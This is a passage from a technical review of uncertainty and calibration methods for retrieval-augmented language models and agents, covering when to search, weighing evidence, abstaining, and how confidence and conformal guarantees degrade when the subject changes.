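All of this depends on confidence scores being well calibrated after the search. If answers marked 0.95 are right only 70% of the time, the search option costs £0.50 + 0.7 × £3 + 0.3 × £2 = £3.20, and the assistant should have handed over at once. Such overconfidence is likely in practice, because retrieved passages tend to lower uncertainty scores even when they don't help.

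### Deciding when to search

Early systems used token probabilities to decide when to search. FLARE (2023) searches when the model gives a token a probability below a threshold, then has the model rewrite its response using the new documents. DRAGIN (2024) ignores common function words, which carry little information, and uses the model's attention weights to write a better query.

*Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?* (Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues, 2025) compared eight pipelines of this kind with 27 simple uncertainty scores, using Llama 3.1 8B and 500 questions from each of six datasets. For the simple scores, the model first answered without documents. A small trained classifier then used the score to decide whether to keep that answer or search once. The table gives the percentage of responses that contained the recorded answer.

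| Dataset | Never search | Always search | Best simple score | Searches per question, best simple score | FLARE | DRAGIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 44.6 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 0.81 | 45.0 | 48.0 |
| SQuAD | 17.6 | 31.2 | 31.8 | 0.96 | 23.8 | 29.8 |
| TriviaQA | 63.6 | 61.0 | 66.2 | 0.28 | 64.8 | 66.6 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 31.8 | 37.4 | 38.4 | 0.98 | 42.4 | 45.6 |
| HotpotQA | 28.6 | 41.0 | 41.4 | 0.99 | 37.2 | 43.0 |
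| MuSiQue | 10.6 | 10.0 | 10.4 | 0.99 | 9.0 | 13.4 |

The fair baseline for the signal is the better of two fixed policies, always searching or never searching. Compared with that baseline, the best simple score gained 2.6 points on TriviaQA, 1.6 on Natural Questions and at most 1 on the other datasets, except MuSiQue, where it lost 0.2. One point is five questions, and the gains are slightly inflated because the column shows the best of 27 scores on each dataset. The clearest success was on TriviaQA, where the model could already answer many questions without searching and did worse when it searched every time. Using the score there avoided nearly three quarters of the searches. On the last three datasets, the classifier searched almost every time, so the results could differ little from always searching.

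DRAGIN led by 7 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA, so Moskvoretskii and colleagues are too generous there when they describe the simple scores as comparable to the pipelines on questions that need several documents. DRAGIN's trigger doesn't seem to be the reason for its lead. Its signal predicted whether the model could answer that dataset's questions without documents with an AUROC of 0.46, compared with 0.68 for mean token entropy. IRCoT, a pipeline that has no uncertainty score and keeps searching until its reasoning reaches an answer, scored 45.4%. The advantage probably comes from searching several times with new queries.

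The simple scores need at most two model calls per question, compared with four to six for DRAGIN. For scores based on agreement, though, this count seems to treat all the samples as one call. A developer can get the full saving with token entropy, which needs only the draft.

### Choosing which evidence to check

A search program ranks passages by relevance, so the top results may all repeat one point. Di Gioia (2026), in *Entropic Claim Resolution*, instead picks the claim that should do most to separate the competing answers. The method starts with several possible answers A, all equally likely, and scores each unchecked claim c by the expected fall in entropy:

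gain(c) = H(A) − expected H(A) after checking c

With three equally likely answers, entropy starts at log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. Suppose a claim is true only if the first answer is right. Checking it leaves 0 bits if it is true (a chance of 1/3) and 1 bit if it is false (a chance of 2/3). The expected remaining entropy is therefore 0.67 bits, and the expected gain is 1.58 − 0.67 = 0.92 bits, calculated before rounding. Checking a claim that fits all three answers gains nothing. The system checks the claim with the highest expected gain, updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule and repeats until entropy is at most 0.3 bits. For two answers, that means a split of about 95% to 5%.

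As a shortcut, the implementation instead multiplies the current entropy by the claim's confidence and by |p₊ − p₋|, where p₊ is the total probability of the answers that cite the claim and p₋ is that of the rest. In the example, the useful claim gets a factor of 1/3 and the useless one gets 1. Di Gioia defends preferring uneven splits as a way to reach a decision quickly, but this formula scores a claim highest when every answer shares it.

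The entropy rule showed no benefit over ranking by relevance. On 300 HotpotQA-style questions with the same retriever and language model, exact-match accuracy was 29.7% with the entropy rule, 31.3% with relevance ranking and 20.7% with random selection. The entropy rule also used about as many claims as relevance ranking (19.7 against 19.9).

Low entropy was also a poor reason to stop. When Di Gioia added pairs of directly contradictory claims, the system using only the entropy rule still settled on one answer after about five claims, with 0.23 bits of entropy left. Adding a bonus for claims that contradict one already checked kept entropy near 1.5 bits, and the system reported an unresolved conflict on all 300 questions. The improvement therefore came from the explicit contradiction check. The test used artificial contradictions and a crude answering program that was almost always wrong,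 so it measures when the system stops, not how well it answers.

### Giving some documents more weight

Uncertainty can also change how the model uses documents it already has. Context-aware decoding compares predictions with and without documents. Li, Khondaker and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compare the documents with one another. Before answering, the model reads each document on its own and says whether it contains enough information to answer the question. The probability of "yes", as a share of "yes" and "no", is the document's sufficiency score q. At each token, the method adds a second score, c, which is higher when the model strongly prefers one next token after reading that document. It then adjusts the logits:

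adjusted = all documents + ε × (best document − worst document)

The best and worst documents are those with the highest and lowest q + c, and ε is the difference between these two sums, capped at 1.

Suppose the full set of documents favours "5%" over "8%" by 0.4 logits. The best document favours "8%" by 2, the worst favours "5%" by 1, and ε is 0.5. The adjustment adds 0.5 × (2 + 1) = 1.5 in favour of "8%", which now leads by 1.1.

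Li and colleagues built a test called DRQA from 568 invented company facts, so that no model could answer from stored knowledge. Each question comes with one correct document and others that are false, outdated or irrelevant. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | 5 documents: ordinary → adjusted | 10 documents: ordinary → adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 11.4 → 16.7 | 7.4 → 12.2 |
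| Qwen3.5-9B | 17.8 → 21.5 | 10.6 → 13.0 |
| Phi-3-medium (14B) | 15.0 → 20.3 | 10.9 → 12.3 |

The method helped every model, but at least 78% of the answers were still wrong. On four standard datasets, the gains were often below one point.

Nearly all the benefit comes from the sufficiency question. With five documents and the smallest model, using q alone scored 16.9%, slightly better than the full method. Using c alone scored 10.4%, worse than both ordinary decoding and choosing the two documents at random (12.9%). A false document can make the next word as predictable as a true one can.

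### Whether the evidence is sufficient

A system could also use the sufficiency score to decide when to abstain. If no document has a high q, the system should search again, and if that doesn't help, it should decline to answer. DRQA can't test this rule because every question comes with a document that answers it. For answers that need two documents, a developer would also have to ask whether the documents are sufficient together.

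The score cannot directly filter out a false document that answers the question. In DRQA, the false documents contain hedges such as "pretty sure", which may have helped the models rely less on them. Most of the gain may come from ignoring irrelevant documents.

### Answering, explaining a conflict or abstaining

A system should respond differently to missing evidence and to contradictory evidence. Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha (2026), in *EVIDENTIALRAG*, keep the two apart while reading the passages, then combine them into one score that decides how to respond. An 8-billion-parameter model reads each passage and gives every candidate answer j an evidence score e_j of zero or more. With M candidates and S = M + Σ e_j,

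belief in answer j = e_j / S, and ignorance = M / S

These shares add up to 1. An irrelevant passage gives no evidence, so its ignorance is 1.

Suppose one passage gives 8 units of evidence that a bridge opened in 1934, and another gives 8 units for 1932. Each has a belief of 0.8 in its own year and an ignorance of 0.2. To combine them, the method multiplies the shares:

- Conflict, where each passage supports a different year: 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64
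- Support for each year, where the other passage is ignorant: 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16
- Ignorance in both: 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04

It then moves 60% of the conflict into ignorance, which gives a final uncertainty of 0.04 + 0.6 × 0.64 = 0.42. Each of the two years gets half of the remaining 0.58. The system answers directly below 0.35, explains the disagreement from 0.35 to 0.65, and abstains at 0.65 or above, so here it would report both years. Two passages that agreed would give an uncertainty of 0.04 and a direct answer, even if one had copied the other.

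The method combines passages one at a time, so their order can change the response. If we add a third passage that gives 8 units for 1934, combining the conflicting pair first gives a final uncertainty of 0.22, and the system answers "1934". Combining the two agreeing passages first gives 0.47, and the system reports a conflict.

Hossain and colleagues tested the system on the ambiguous part of CRAG, where the retrieved evidence is unreliable or contradictory. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model generating the answers, 34.8% of responses contained an unsupported or contradicted claim, compared with 54.1% without the routing step. Routing also raised the share of conflicts that the system explained properly from 29.8% to 51.2%. On ordinary CRAG questions, accuracy was 53.8%, compared with 54.1% for Corrective RAG, a system that grades its documents and takes corrective steps when they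 look unreliable.

Some of the improvement on ambiguous questions comes from answering less often. EvidentialRAG abstained on 39.2% of them, compared with 25.1% for Corrective RAG, which had an error rate of 45.3% across all its responses, including refusals. If refusals contain no false claims, about 57% of the answers EvidentialRAG did give had an error, compared with 60% for Corrective RAG. Hossain and colleagues argue that abstaining more often doesn't explain all of the improvement, since the factuality F1 score also rose, from 38.5 to 47.1.

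They chose the thresholds using validation data rather than deriving them from costs. Their own test suggests the thresholds could be improved. Raising them to 0.50 and 0.80 reduced errors to 32.1% and abstentions to 28.4%, although the system explained slightly fewer conflicts. A company could use the decision rule to choose between these settings once it had assigned a cost to each outcome.

### When repeated searches confirm the first mistake

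A loop can also become more confident for the wrong reason. One example in *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path* (Julka, 2026) is a question about which pharaoh is honoured by the temple in front of the Osireion, an ancient Egyptian monument. The answer is Seti I, but the search program goes to Ramesses II, whose temple is nearby, and the model answers "Ramesses II" in all five samples.

Julka calls this retrieval-state lock-in. Let c be the set of retrieved documents and r the response to question x. Then

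p(r | x) = Σ p(r | x, c) × p(c | x), summed over the possible sets c

If the search program nearly always returns the same results, repeated sampling varies only the model's wording and reasoning about them. Those results may be coherent but wrong, as with Ramesses II, or the search may return nothing, in which case the model repeats an answer from stored knowledge.

Julka measured how often this could happen with GPT-4o-mini on six sets of questions, taking five samples per question. The samples showed no disagreement for 42% of wrong answers with a search program that follows links in a knowledge graph, and for 59% with ordinary embedding search. These figures are upper limits on lock-in, because a model can also repeat its own misconception despite good documents. Even with 20 samples per question on 2WikiMultiHopQA, 68% of errors under embedding search showed no disagreement.

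Mistakes could build up when a model searches in a loop. A confident but wrong first draft might end the search early, or it might put a wrong name into the next query, which returns more documents about the wrong person. Later answers would then agree because they share the same starting point. Julka warns that this risk compounds in agents but does not measure it. Methods that reword the query or start a new line of search, such as R2C, are more likely to expose the mistake than sampling again.

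Checks on the evidence can help too. Julka also tests whether the retrieved passages contradict the answer and whether the graph connects the answer to the question. At least one of these checks flagged 134 of the 141 unanimous errors under graph search, but they also raise many false alarms. One rule accepts an answer only when the samples agree reasonably well and both checks pass. It accepted 86 of 1,117 answers (7.7%), and 91.9% of those were correct, compared with 69.7% of all answers.

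That comparison exaggerates the gain. More than half of the accepted answers came from a clinical dataset on which the system was already right 95% of the time. Answers picked at random, with the same number from each dataset, would have been right about 81% of the time. Ranking only by disagreement among samples also reached 81.4% accuracy at the same acceptance rate, so the two extra checks added about 10 points.

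Using the figures from the warranty example, the strict rule would cost about £1.91 per question, compared with £3.03 for answering everything and £2 for handing everything to staff. The rule is therefore hardly better than having no system. It makes sense only where errors are very expensive, or where another method can handle some of the questions it rejects.

### Agents that take many actions

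An agent is a language model that acts over many turns, for example by searching a database, asking a user questions or booking a flight. Small uncertainties accumulate over those turns. If each of 20 steps has an independent 98% chance of being right and no mistake can be undone, the task succeeds only 67% of the time.

Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, write the uncertainty of a whole task as a sum over its turns:

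U(task) = U(request) + Σ [U(action) + U(observation)]

An observation is what comes back after an action, such as a user's reply or a database record. The sum follows from the chain rule for entropy, with each term conditional on what has already happened.

Uncertainty scores designed for single answers work poorly for agents. Oh and colleagues tested three of them on τ²-bench, a set of customer-service tasks with simulated users, averaging each score over the agent's whole run. The table gives the AUROC for telling successful runs from failed ones.

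| Agent and task | Success rate | Token probability | Token entropy | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, retail | 51% | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4.1, telecom | 52% | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Kimi-K2.5, retail | 45% | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Kimi-K2.5, telecom | 97% | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

The last row is based on very few failures. On telecom tasks, average uncertainty fell more sharply towards the end of failed runs than towards the end of successful ones, so growing confidence did not indicate success.

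The weak results have several causes. A long run contains many tokens that are irrelevant to success, and an average can hide one disastrous step. Several next actions may be equally good, so spread-out probabilities don't necessarily indicate ignorance. The agent's model also poorly estimates how predictable a user's replies are. Its probabilities for simulated users' messages differed markedly from those of the model that wrote them. Sampling many complete runs would avoid some of these problems but takes too much computation for long tasks. Progress is also hard to measure because only 4 of the 44 agent benchmarks that Oh and colleagues surveyed label every turn.

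A plain sum also penalises an agent for asking questions. Suppose a user wants "the morning flight to London" and four flights fit equally well, which is 2 bits of uncertainty. If the agent confidently books the first flight, its total stays at 2 bits. If it asks which flight the user wants, the reply could be any of the four, which adds 2 bits and brings the total to 4.

Oh and colleagues propose that when an action gathers information and has a sound basis in the conversation or stored data, the system should subtract from the total uncertainty the information that the observation gives about the original request. Every other action adds its uncertainty as before. The agent that asked now ends at 2 − 2 = 0 bits, and the one that guessed stays at 2 bits.

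The proposal is a prototype, and its parts are hard to build. A classifier has to decide which actions are informative and well founded, and estimating information gain from free text is notoriously difficult. The proposal helps guard against lock-in because it counts only information that is new given the conversation so far. Ten pages repeating the same claim should therefore lower uncertainty only once. But if the claim is false, the first page still lowers uncertainty when it should not.

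For now, the cost rule is more practical if developers apply it to each action. Looking up a timetable is quick and reversible, so the agent can do it even when unsure. If a wrong non-refundable ticket costs £200 and asking the user takes £1 worth of their time, the agent should buy without asking only if it is more than 99.5% likely to be right. None of the scores tested on τ²-bench is good enough to establish that, so the agent should ask before every such purchase.

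## Whether confidence stays accurate on new subjects and tasks

A rule for when to answer, search or abstain works only if the system's confidence is accurate on the questions it is getting now. Developers mostly fit and test their methods on one kind of question, and results on other kinds tend to be worse. For example, RLCR's expected calibration error was 0.03 on questions like those in its training but averaged 0.21 on six other datasets. That average doesn't show what went wrong, and the right fix depends on the cause.

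### Three kinds of failure

Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly and is perfectly calibrated, with a confidence of 0.8 on half its answers and 0.4 on the rest. Its users then move to a harder subject, and its accuracy falls to 30%.

In the mildest case, the ranking survives but the level drifts. Right answers get the same mix of scores as before, and so do wrong answers, but there are more wrong ones. AUROC depends only on those two mixes, so it stays at 0.71. The correct confidence follows from Bayes' rule:

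new odds = old odds × (0.3 / 0.7) / (0.6 / 0.4) = old odds × 0.286

Once this model's accuracy has halved, the odds that an answer with a confidence of 0.8 is right fall from 4:1 to 1.14:1. That confidence should therefore be 0.53, and a confidence of 0.4 should be 0.16. A user who wants to act only on answers with an 80% chance of being right would need an original score of 0.93, which the model never gives. Average confidence falls only from 0.60 to 0.55, so it gives little warning of the drop in accuracy.

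In a worse case, the scores also fail to rank right answers above wrong ones on the new subject. Lowering every score would correct the average confidence but still wouldn't show which answers to reject.

Confidence can also stay unchanged while accuracy falls. The model still assigns 0.8 confidence to half its answers and 0.4 to the rest, so ECE is at least 0.30, and nobody watching the confidence scores would notice a change.

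Finlay and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model only on mathematics, and their tests of it showed all three failures. The tests included GPQA, here a set of 198 very hard multiple-choice science questions, and SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions that the model nearly always gets wrong.

| Training reward | Test | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | Mathematics | 82.6% | 0.03 | 0.81 |
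| RLCR | TriviaQA | 56.2% | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| RLCR | GPQA | 42.8% | 0.13 | 0.62 |
| Correctness only | Mathematics | 83.3% | 0.16 | 0.53 |
| Correctness only | SimpleQA | 5.1% | 0.94 | 0.51 |

With RLCR, the model's confidence ranked correct answers above incorrect ones as well on trivia as on mathematics, but it was further from the model's actual accuracy on trivia. On GPQA, both the ranking and the match to accuracy were worse. With the correctness-only reward, the figures imply an average confidence of about 0.99 on both tests, although accuracy fell from 83% on one to 5% on the other.

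### What models learn when they predict their own accuracy

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten small open-weight models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The models made each prediction before answering, and they answered without writing out any reasoning. This let Yax and colleagues read two exact numbers from the probabilities of the options. Accuracy on a question is the probability of the right option. Consistency measures how concentrated the probabilities are, whichever option they favour:

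consistency = 1 − H / log M

where H is the entropy over the M options. Suppose a model gives one of four options a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each. Its consistency is 0.88. Its accuracy is 0.97 if the favoured option is right and 0.01 if one of the others is.

Each model received a small set of adjustable weights and a linear probe on its final activations, and training minimised the squared difference between the probe's output and the model's accuracy. The questions came from general exams, medical exams and machine-generated arithmetic. Whole topics were held out of training; for medicine, these were ophthalmology, physiology and skin.

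Before training, the models' stated confidence had a correlation of 0.04 with their accuracy on the held-out topics. After training, the probe's correlation was 0.73. This comparison mixes the effect of training with the effect of switching from a written number to a probe. A cleaner baseline is hard to find because an untrained probe gives arbitrary values.

On held-out medical topics, the trained confidence of Qwen3.5-9B tracked consistency (correlation 0.94) more closely than accuracy (0.81). It never fell below 0.25, the accuracy of random guessing, although the model did much worse than that on many questions because it kept choosing the same wrong option. On held-out arithmetic, confidence tracked accuracy (0.99) more closely than consistency (0.84). These four correlations come from one training run of one model, but most of the other models showed the same contrast.

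Yax and colleagues attribute the contrast to how similar the held-out questions were to the training questions. The held-out arithmetic was multiplication by a one-digit number, which is close to the one-digit addition and two-digit multiplication in the training questions, while ophthalmology had no such close match. Confidence also followed consistency when they tested the arithmetic-trained models on medical and general exams. The order of learning supports the same explanation. Confidence followed consistency early in training. With repeated passes over the general and medical exams, it came to match accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions but not on the held-out topics.

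But distance only roughly predicts which of the two numbers confidence will match better. Across 38,581 test questions, the correlation was 0.49, so distance accounts for about a quarter of the variation. The evidence that confidence can follow accuracy on new questions comes from arithmetic, where every question has the same form.

This result means that labelled questions help developers catch repeated errors mainly on similar questions. If a model puts a probability of 0.97 on a wrong option in a distant subject, the trained confidence would probably be high too, just as semantic entropy would rate the model as certain. This fits Cho and colleagues' earlier finding that probes caught popular misconceptions after training on other questions from the same dataset. The weakness could matter more in larger models, because Tan and colleagues found that repeated errors make up a larger share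 of mistakes as models grow. Yax and colleagues did not test large models or models that reason before answering.

The signal also seems to be more than a copy of the output probabilities. When Yax and colleagues moved the probe to the middle of the network, confidence still followed consistency but largely stopped following accuracy.

### From mathematics to science and trivia

CALIBER, which trains a model to state its confidence both before and after reasoning, gives better evidence of useful transfer. Finlay and colleagues trained it on mathematics and tested the final confidence on the three unfamiliar datasets. They chose the checkpoint using mathematics questions and kept it for these tests, so checkpoint selection inflates the mathematics results but not the transfer results.

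The last column of the table gives a simple baseline, the Brier score the model would get if its confidence in every answer equaled its accuracy on that dataset. This score is accuracy × (1 − accuracy).

| Test and model size | Accuracy | ECE: RLCR | ECE: CALIBER | AUROC: CALIBER | Brier: CALIBER | Brier: constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, 7B | 38.2% | 0.149 | 0.093 | 0.585 | 0.246 | 0.236 |
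| GPQA, 30B | 58.0% | 0.130 | 0.025 | 0.731 | 0.205 | 0.244 |
| TriviaQA, 7B | 63.0% | 0.161 | 0.082 | 0.809 | 0.173 | 0.233 |
| TriviaQA, 30B | 57.0% | 0.144 | 0.111 | 0.857 | 0.170 | 0.245 |
| SimpleQA, 7B | 5.0% | 0.546 | 0.296 | 0.669 | 0.163 | 0.048 |
| SimpleQA, 30B | 4.9% | 0.437 | 0.399 | 0.673 | 0.214 | 0.047 |

CALIBER had a lower ECE than RLCR in every comparison, but it was not always well calibrated. On GPQA, the larger model's confidence was close to its accuracy. On TriviaQA, the calibration error of about 0.1 is tolerable for a rough decision but too large for a high-stakes one. On SimpleQA, the ECE implies that the models' average confidence was roughly 0.35 and 0.45, although their answers were right 5% of the time.

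Giving every answer the same confidence, equal to the model's accuracy on the dataset, beats CALIBER on SimpleQA with both models and on GPQA with the smaller one. This baseline is demanding because it requires labels from the new dataset, but a developer who has those labels would do better to use it than CALIBER in these three cases. In the other three cases, CALIBER's confidence does help indicate which answers are right. NOVA's 8-point gain outside its training conditions also doesn't show how large the remaining error is.

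It is surprising that training on mathematics helps with trivia at all. The model may have learned to detect something general, such as how consistently it would give the same answer. Finlay and colleagues suggest instead that stating a confidence before reasoning teaches the model to recognise difficult questions, but they did not test this directly.

### Calibration from pairs of answers

If consistency is what transfers, developers could train on it directly and do without labels. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, do this with as few as two answers per question:

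1. Give the first answer a score. This can be its token probability, or the output of a small classifier that predicts from the model's activations whether a second answer would agree.
2. On a separate set of questions, draw a second answer and record 1 if it agrees with the first and 0 if it doesn't.
3. Fit a step function that never decreases from the scores to these ones and zeros. If the second answer agrees on 55 of 100 questions with scores near 0.7, then 0.7 becomes a confidence of about 0.55.
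4. In use, generate one answer and convert its score.

A single 1 or 0 says little about one question, but the average over many questions with similar scores estimates how often the model would repeat such answers. Their theorem guarantees that the confidence approaches this repeat rate as the number of questions grows. It does not guarantee agreement with the truth, and it no longer applies if the new questions come from a different distribution. For correctness,

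calibration error ≤ error in predicting repetition + gap between repetition and correctness

Zollo and colleagues tested nine reasoning models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. For the language shifts, they fitted the method on mathematics problems in some languages and tested it on problems in others, for example fitting on Romance languages and testing on Arabic, English, Indonesian and Russian. For the other shifts, they moved between two mathematics datasets or among three question-answering datasets. The table gives average ECE.

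| Confidence | New languages | New mathematics dataset | New question-answering dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number | 0.175 | 0.135 | 0.398 |
| Token probability | 0.135 | 0.101 | 0.290 |
| Token probability, converted | 0.081 | 0.140 | 0.180 |
| Trained classifier, converted | 0.076 | 0.095 | 0.157 |
| Agreement among 100 samples | 0.045 | 0.035 | 0.141 |

Of the methods that need only one answer when in use, the trained classifier did best. Its gain over plain token probability was large for new languages and question-answering datasets but negligible for mathematics, where converting the token probabilities made them worse. Moving from the same dataset to a new one raised the classifier's ECE from 0.046 to 0.095 on mathematics and from 0.119 to 0.157 on question answering. These shifts are fairly mild because the task stays the same.

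Even with 100 samples per question, the ECE on question answering was still 0.14, so better estimates of agreement would not be enough to fix the problem. Zollo and colleagues acknowledge that when a model is consistently wrong, the method assigns high confidence to its wrong answers.

### Probes and shortcuts in the question

A probe can look accurate because it has learned which kinds of question a model gets wrong. For example, if a model is good at geography and bad at history, a probe can do well by recognising the subject without learning anything about individual answers.

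Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, tested how well the question alone predicts whether Llama 3 8B will answer correctly. They trained a classifier on question embeddings from a text-embedding model with 22.7 million parameters, which is too small to store many facts. The classifier's AUROC was 0.83 on ParaRel, a set of simple factual questions, compared with 0.89 for a probe on Llama's activations.

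They then rearranged the data so that training and test questions came from different domains. The table gives AUROC before and after this change. Mintaka is another set of factual questions, used here without the yes-or-no ones, and Explain requires longer answers.

| Predictor | ParaRel | Mintaka | Explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question text only | 0.83 → 0.58 | 0.64 → 0.62 | 0.69 → 0.62 |
| Probe on Llama's activations | 0.89 → 0.70 | 0.76 → 0.73 | 0.85 → 0.69 |
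| Token confidence, ordinary prompt | 0.71 → 0.60 | 0.65 → 0.69 | 0.49 → 0.51 |
| Token confidence, one-word answers | 0.69 → 0.73 | 0.72 → 0.76 | 0.63 → 0.62 |

On new domains, token confidence beat the probe on ParaRel and Mintaka when the prompt asked for one-word answers. The probe still did better on Explain, perhaps because one word is a poor summary of a long explanation. With an ordinary prompt, the probe did better on all three datasets. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama showed the same pattern. For the 8-billion-parameter model, combining the probe with one-word confidence was the safest choice, with scores of 0.76, 0.75 and 0.70 on new domains.

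Seo and colleagues subtract the question-only score from the probe's score and treat the remainder as the model's awareness of its own knowledge. On ParaRel, that remainder grows from 6 points to 13 when the domains change, even though the probe gets much worse. AUROC can't be split this cleanly, because two predictors can use overlapping information. Calling everything in the question a shortcut is also a little harsh, since a model's weakness at history is good evidence about its next history answer. That evidence stops helping when the next question is about a subject the labels didn't cover, which is much the same limit Yax and colleagues found.

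### Refitting on new labels

If the ranking survives, a developer can label some answers from the new subject and refit the scale. The usual method is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by one number τ before the softmax:

p_i = exp(z_i / τ) / Σ exp(z_j / τ)

A τ above 1 lowers the model's confidence, and a τ below 1 raises it. The most probable option stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change.

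The labels used to fit a temperature should come from the kind of task the model will be used on. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared temperatures fitted on exam questions with temperatures fitted on a general question-answering dataset. Its method, CALM, instead trains the model to spread probability more evenly, with a constraint that keeps it fitting the correct answers. The table gives ECE on exam questions.

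| Model | No adjustment | Temperature from general questions | Temperature from exam questions | CALM, trained on general questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu 8B | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.022 | 0.105 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.029 | 0.038 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.059 | 0.088 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.056 | 0.082 |

Fitting the temperature on a different kind of question from those in the test left two of the four models with worse calibration than no adjustment. CALM improved calibration for all four, but it cut Mistral's accuracy from 59.8% to 51.6%. A single temperature fitted on labeled questions of the same kind as the test did better than CALM on every model, so collecting these labels is worth trying before more elaborate methods.

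Recalibration may need only a small number of labels. Khan and Misri (2026), in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, refitted a classifier that picks from a list of options, using 1,065 artificial questions labelled by language models. Its overall ECE of 0.073 looked fine, but it was overconfident on questions with 12 options, where its average confidence was 0.95 and its accuracy 72%, and slightly underconfident on questions with three to five. Using a single temperature for all questions raised the overall ECE to 0.173. The classifier has 421 million parameters and is not a chat model, so the exact figures may not carry over.

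Fitting a separate temperature for each group lowered the average group ECE from 0.143 to 0.073, or to 0.089 with only ten labelled questions per group. When Khan and Misri fitted the temperatures on six of their seven test sets and applied them to the seventh, the average was 0.099. Part of the gain was therefore lost on unfamiliar questions, even though one language model had written all the questions.

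Ten labels can reveal a large error, but they are too few to estimate accuracy precisely. Even 100 labels leave a wide range. In the opening example, suppose a developer labels 100 answers from the new subject and finds 30 right. The 95% interval for accuracy runs from about 21% to 39%, so an answer with the old confidence of 0.8 could now have a probability of being right anywhere from 0.41 to 0.63. That is enough to stop treating the confidence as 0.8, but the range is too wide for a decision that depends on the difference between 50% and 60%.

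Refitting assumes that the new labels are correct, that they come from the kind of questions the system will keep receiving, and that the scores still tend to rank right answers above wrong ones. If many repeated errors in a subject score as high as right answers, temperature scaling can only lower confidence in both.

### Updating without labels

Labels take time, and a system may change subject without warning. Hedna, Strich and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation*, propose a method called SECL that updates a model's stated confidence during use. It works in four steps:

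1. A program tracks the entropy of the model's output and raises an alarm when it has been above its running average by enough in total.
2. For the next 50 questions, the original model judges whether its answer is true, and does the same for several alternative answers. The program turns these P(True) values into a confidence by comparing the chosen answer with the alternatives.
3. If the stated confidence differs clearly from this self-check, a small update moves it part of the way. With a stated confidence of 0.90 and a self-check of 0.30, the target is 0.825, because the method limits the difference to 0.15 and then takes half of it.
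4. The updated model answers the following questions until the next alarm, and later updates build on the earlier ones.

Hedna and colleagues tested SECL on a stream of 2,000 questions that moved from school mathematics to general exams, school science and common misconceptions.

| Model | ECE: stated → SECL | AUROC: stated → SECL | AUROC: self-check | Brier: SECL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.170 → 0.050 | 0.510 → 0.587 | 0.694 | 0.241 |
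| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.225 → 0.083 | 0.684 → 0.643 | 0.718 | 0.222 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.256 → 0.056 | 0.558 → 0.548 | 0.650 | 0.254 |
| Phi 3.5 Mini | 0.251 → 0.110 | 0.600 → 0.521 | 0.675 | 0.251 |

ECE fell sharply, but the ranking of answers by confidence got worse in three of the four models and was close to guessing in two. For Gemma and Phi, SECL's confidence was no better than writing "50%" beside every answer, which gives a Brier score of 0.25 whatever the accuracy. SECL had mostly learned a sensible average level of confidence. The self-check ranked answers better in every model, so a developer who needs to filter answers would do better to use it directly, although it takes six passes through the model per question instead of SECL's 1.8 to 4.6.

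The gains also depend on the order of subjects. With the order reversed, ECE fell only to 0.189 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.173 for Phi.

SECL assumes that the self-check is better calibrated than the stated confidence. Hedna and colleagues chose four models for which this was true. It was not true for Qwen2.5-3B, and SECL brought no improvement. When they replaced the self-check with agreement among ten samples, the ECE of Llama 3.2 3B rose to 0.432, from 0.170 before any training. Agreement was a useful target for the reasoning models that Zollo and colleagues tested. Because the same signal can work for some models and fail for others, a developer has to check it on labelled answers before trusting it, which requires some of the labels that SECL was meant to avoid.

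The method also assumes that the model's output becomes less predictable when the subject changes. The alarm responds only to a rise in entropy, so it would probably miss a subject on which the model repeats confident errors, which is where an update is most needed. Regularly checking a sample of labelled answers would detect these errors. Fifty labelled answers are enough to notice a fall in accuracy from 60% to 30%, even if every confidence score stays the same.

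## Why guaranteed error rates fail when conditions change

Conformal prediction guarantees its error rate only while new cases are exchangeable with the labelled cases used to set the threshold. If the questions get harder or an operator changes how the model runs, coverage can fall far below its target.

### A threshold fitted on easy questions

Suppose a developer uses easy multiple-choice questions to set a threshold with a 90% target. The table shows how often the model's probability for the right option falls in each range.

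| Probability of the right option | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 75% | 40% |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 15% | 20% |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 7% | 25% |
| Below 0.1 | 3% | 15% |

On easy questions, the model gives the right option a probability of at least 0.3 in 90% of cases, so the prediction set includes every option with a probability of at least 0.3. On hard questions, the same rule includes the right option only 60% of the time. If users ask equal numbers of easy and hard questions, coverage is 75%.

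The ranking step of the proof fails here because 40% of hard questions have scores as bad as those of the worst 10% of easy questions.

### The same questions at a different temperature

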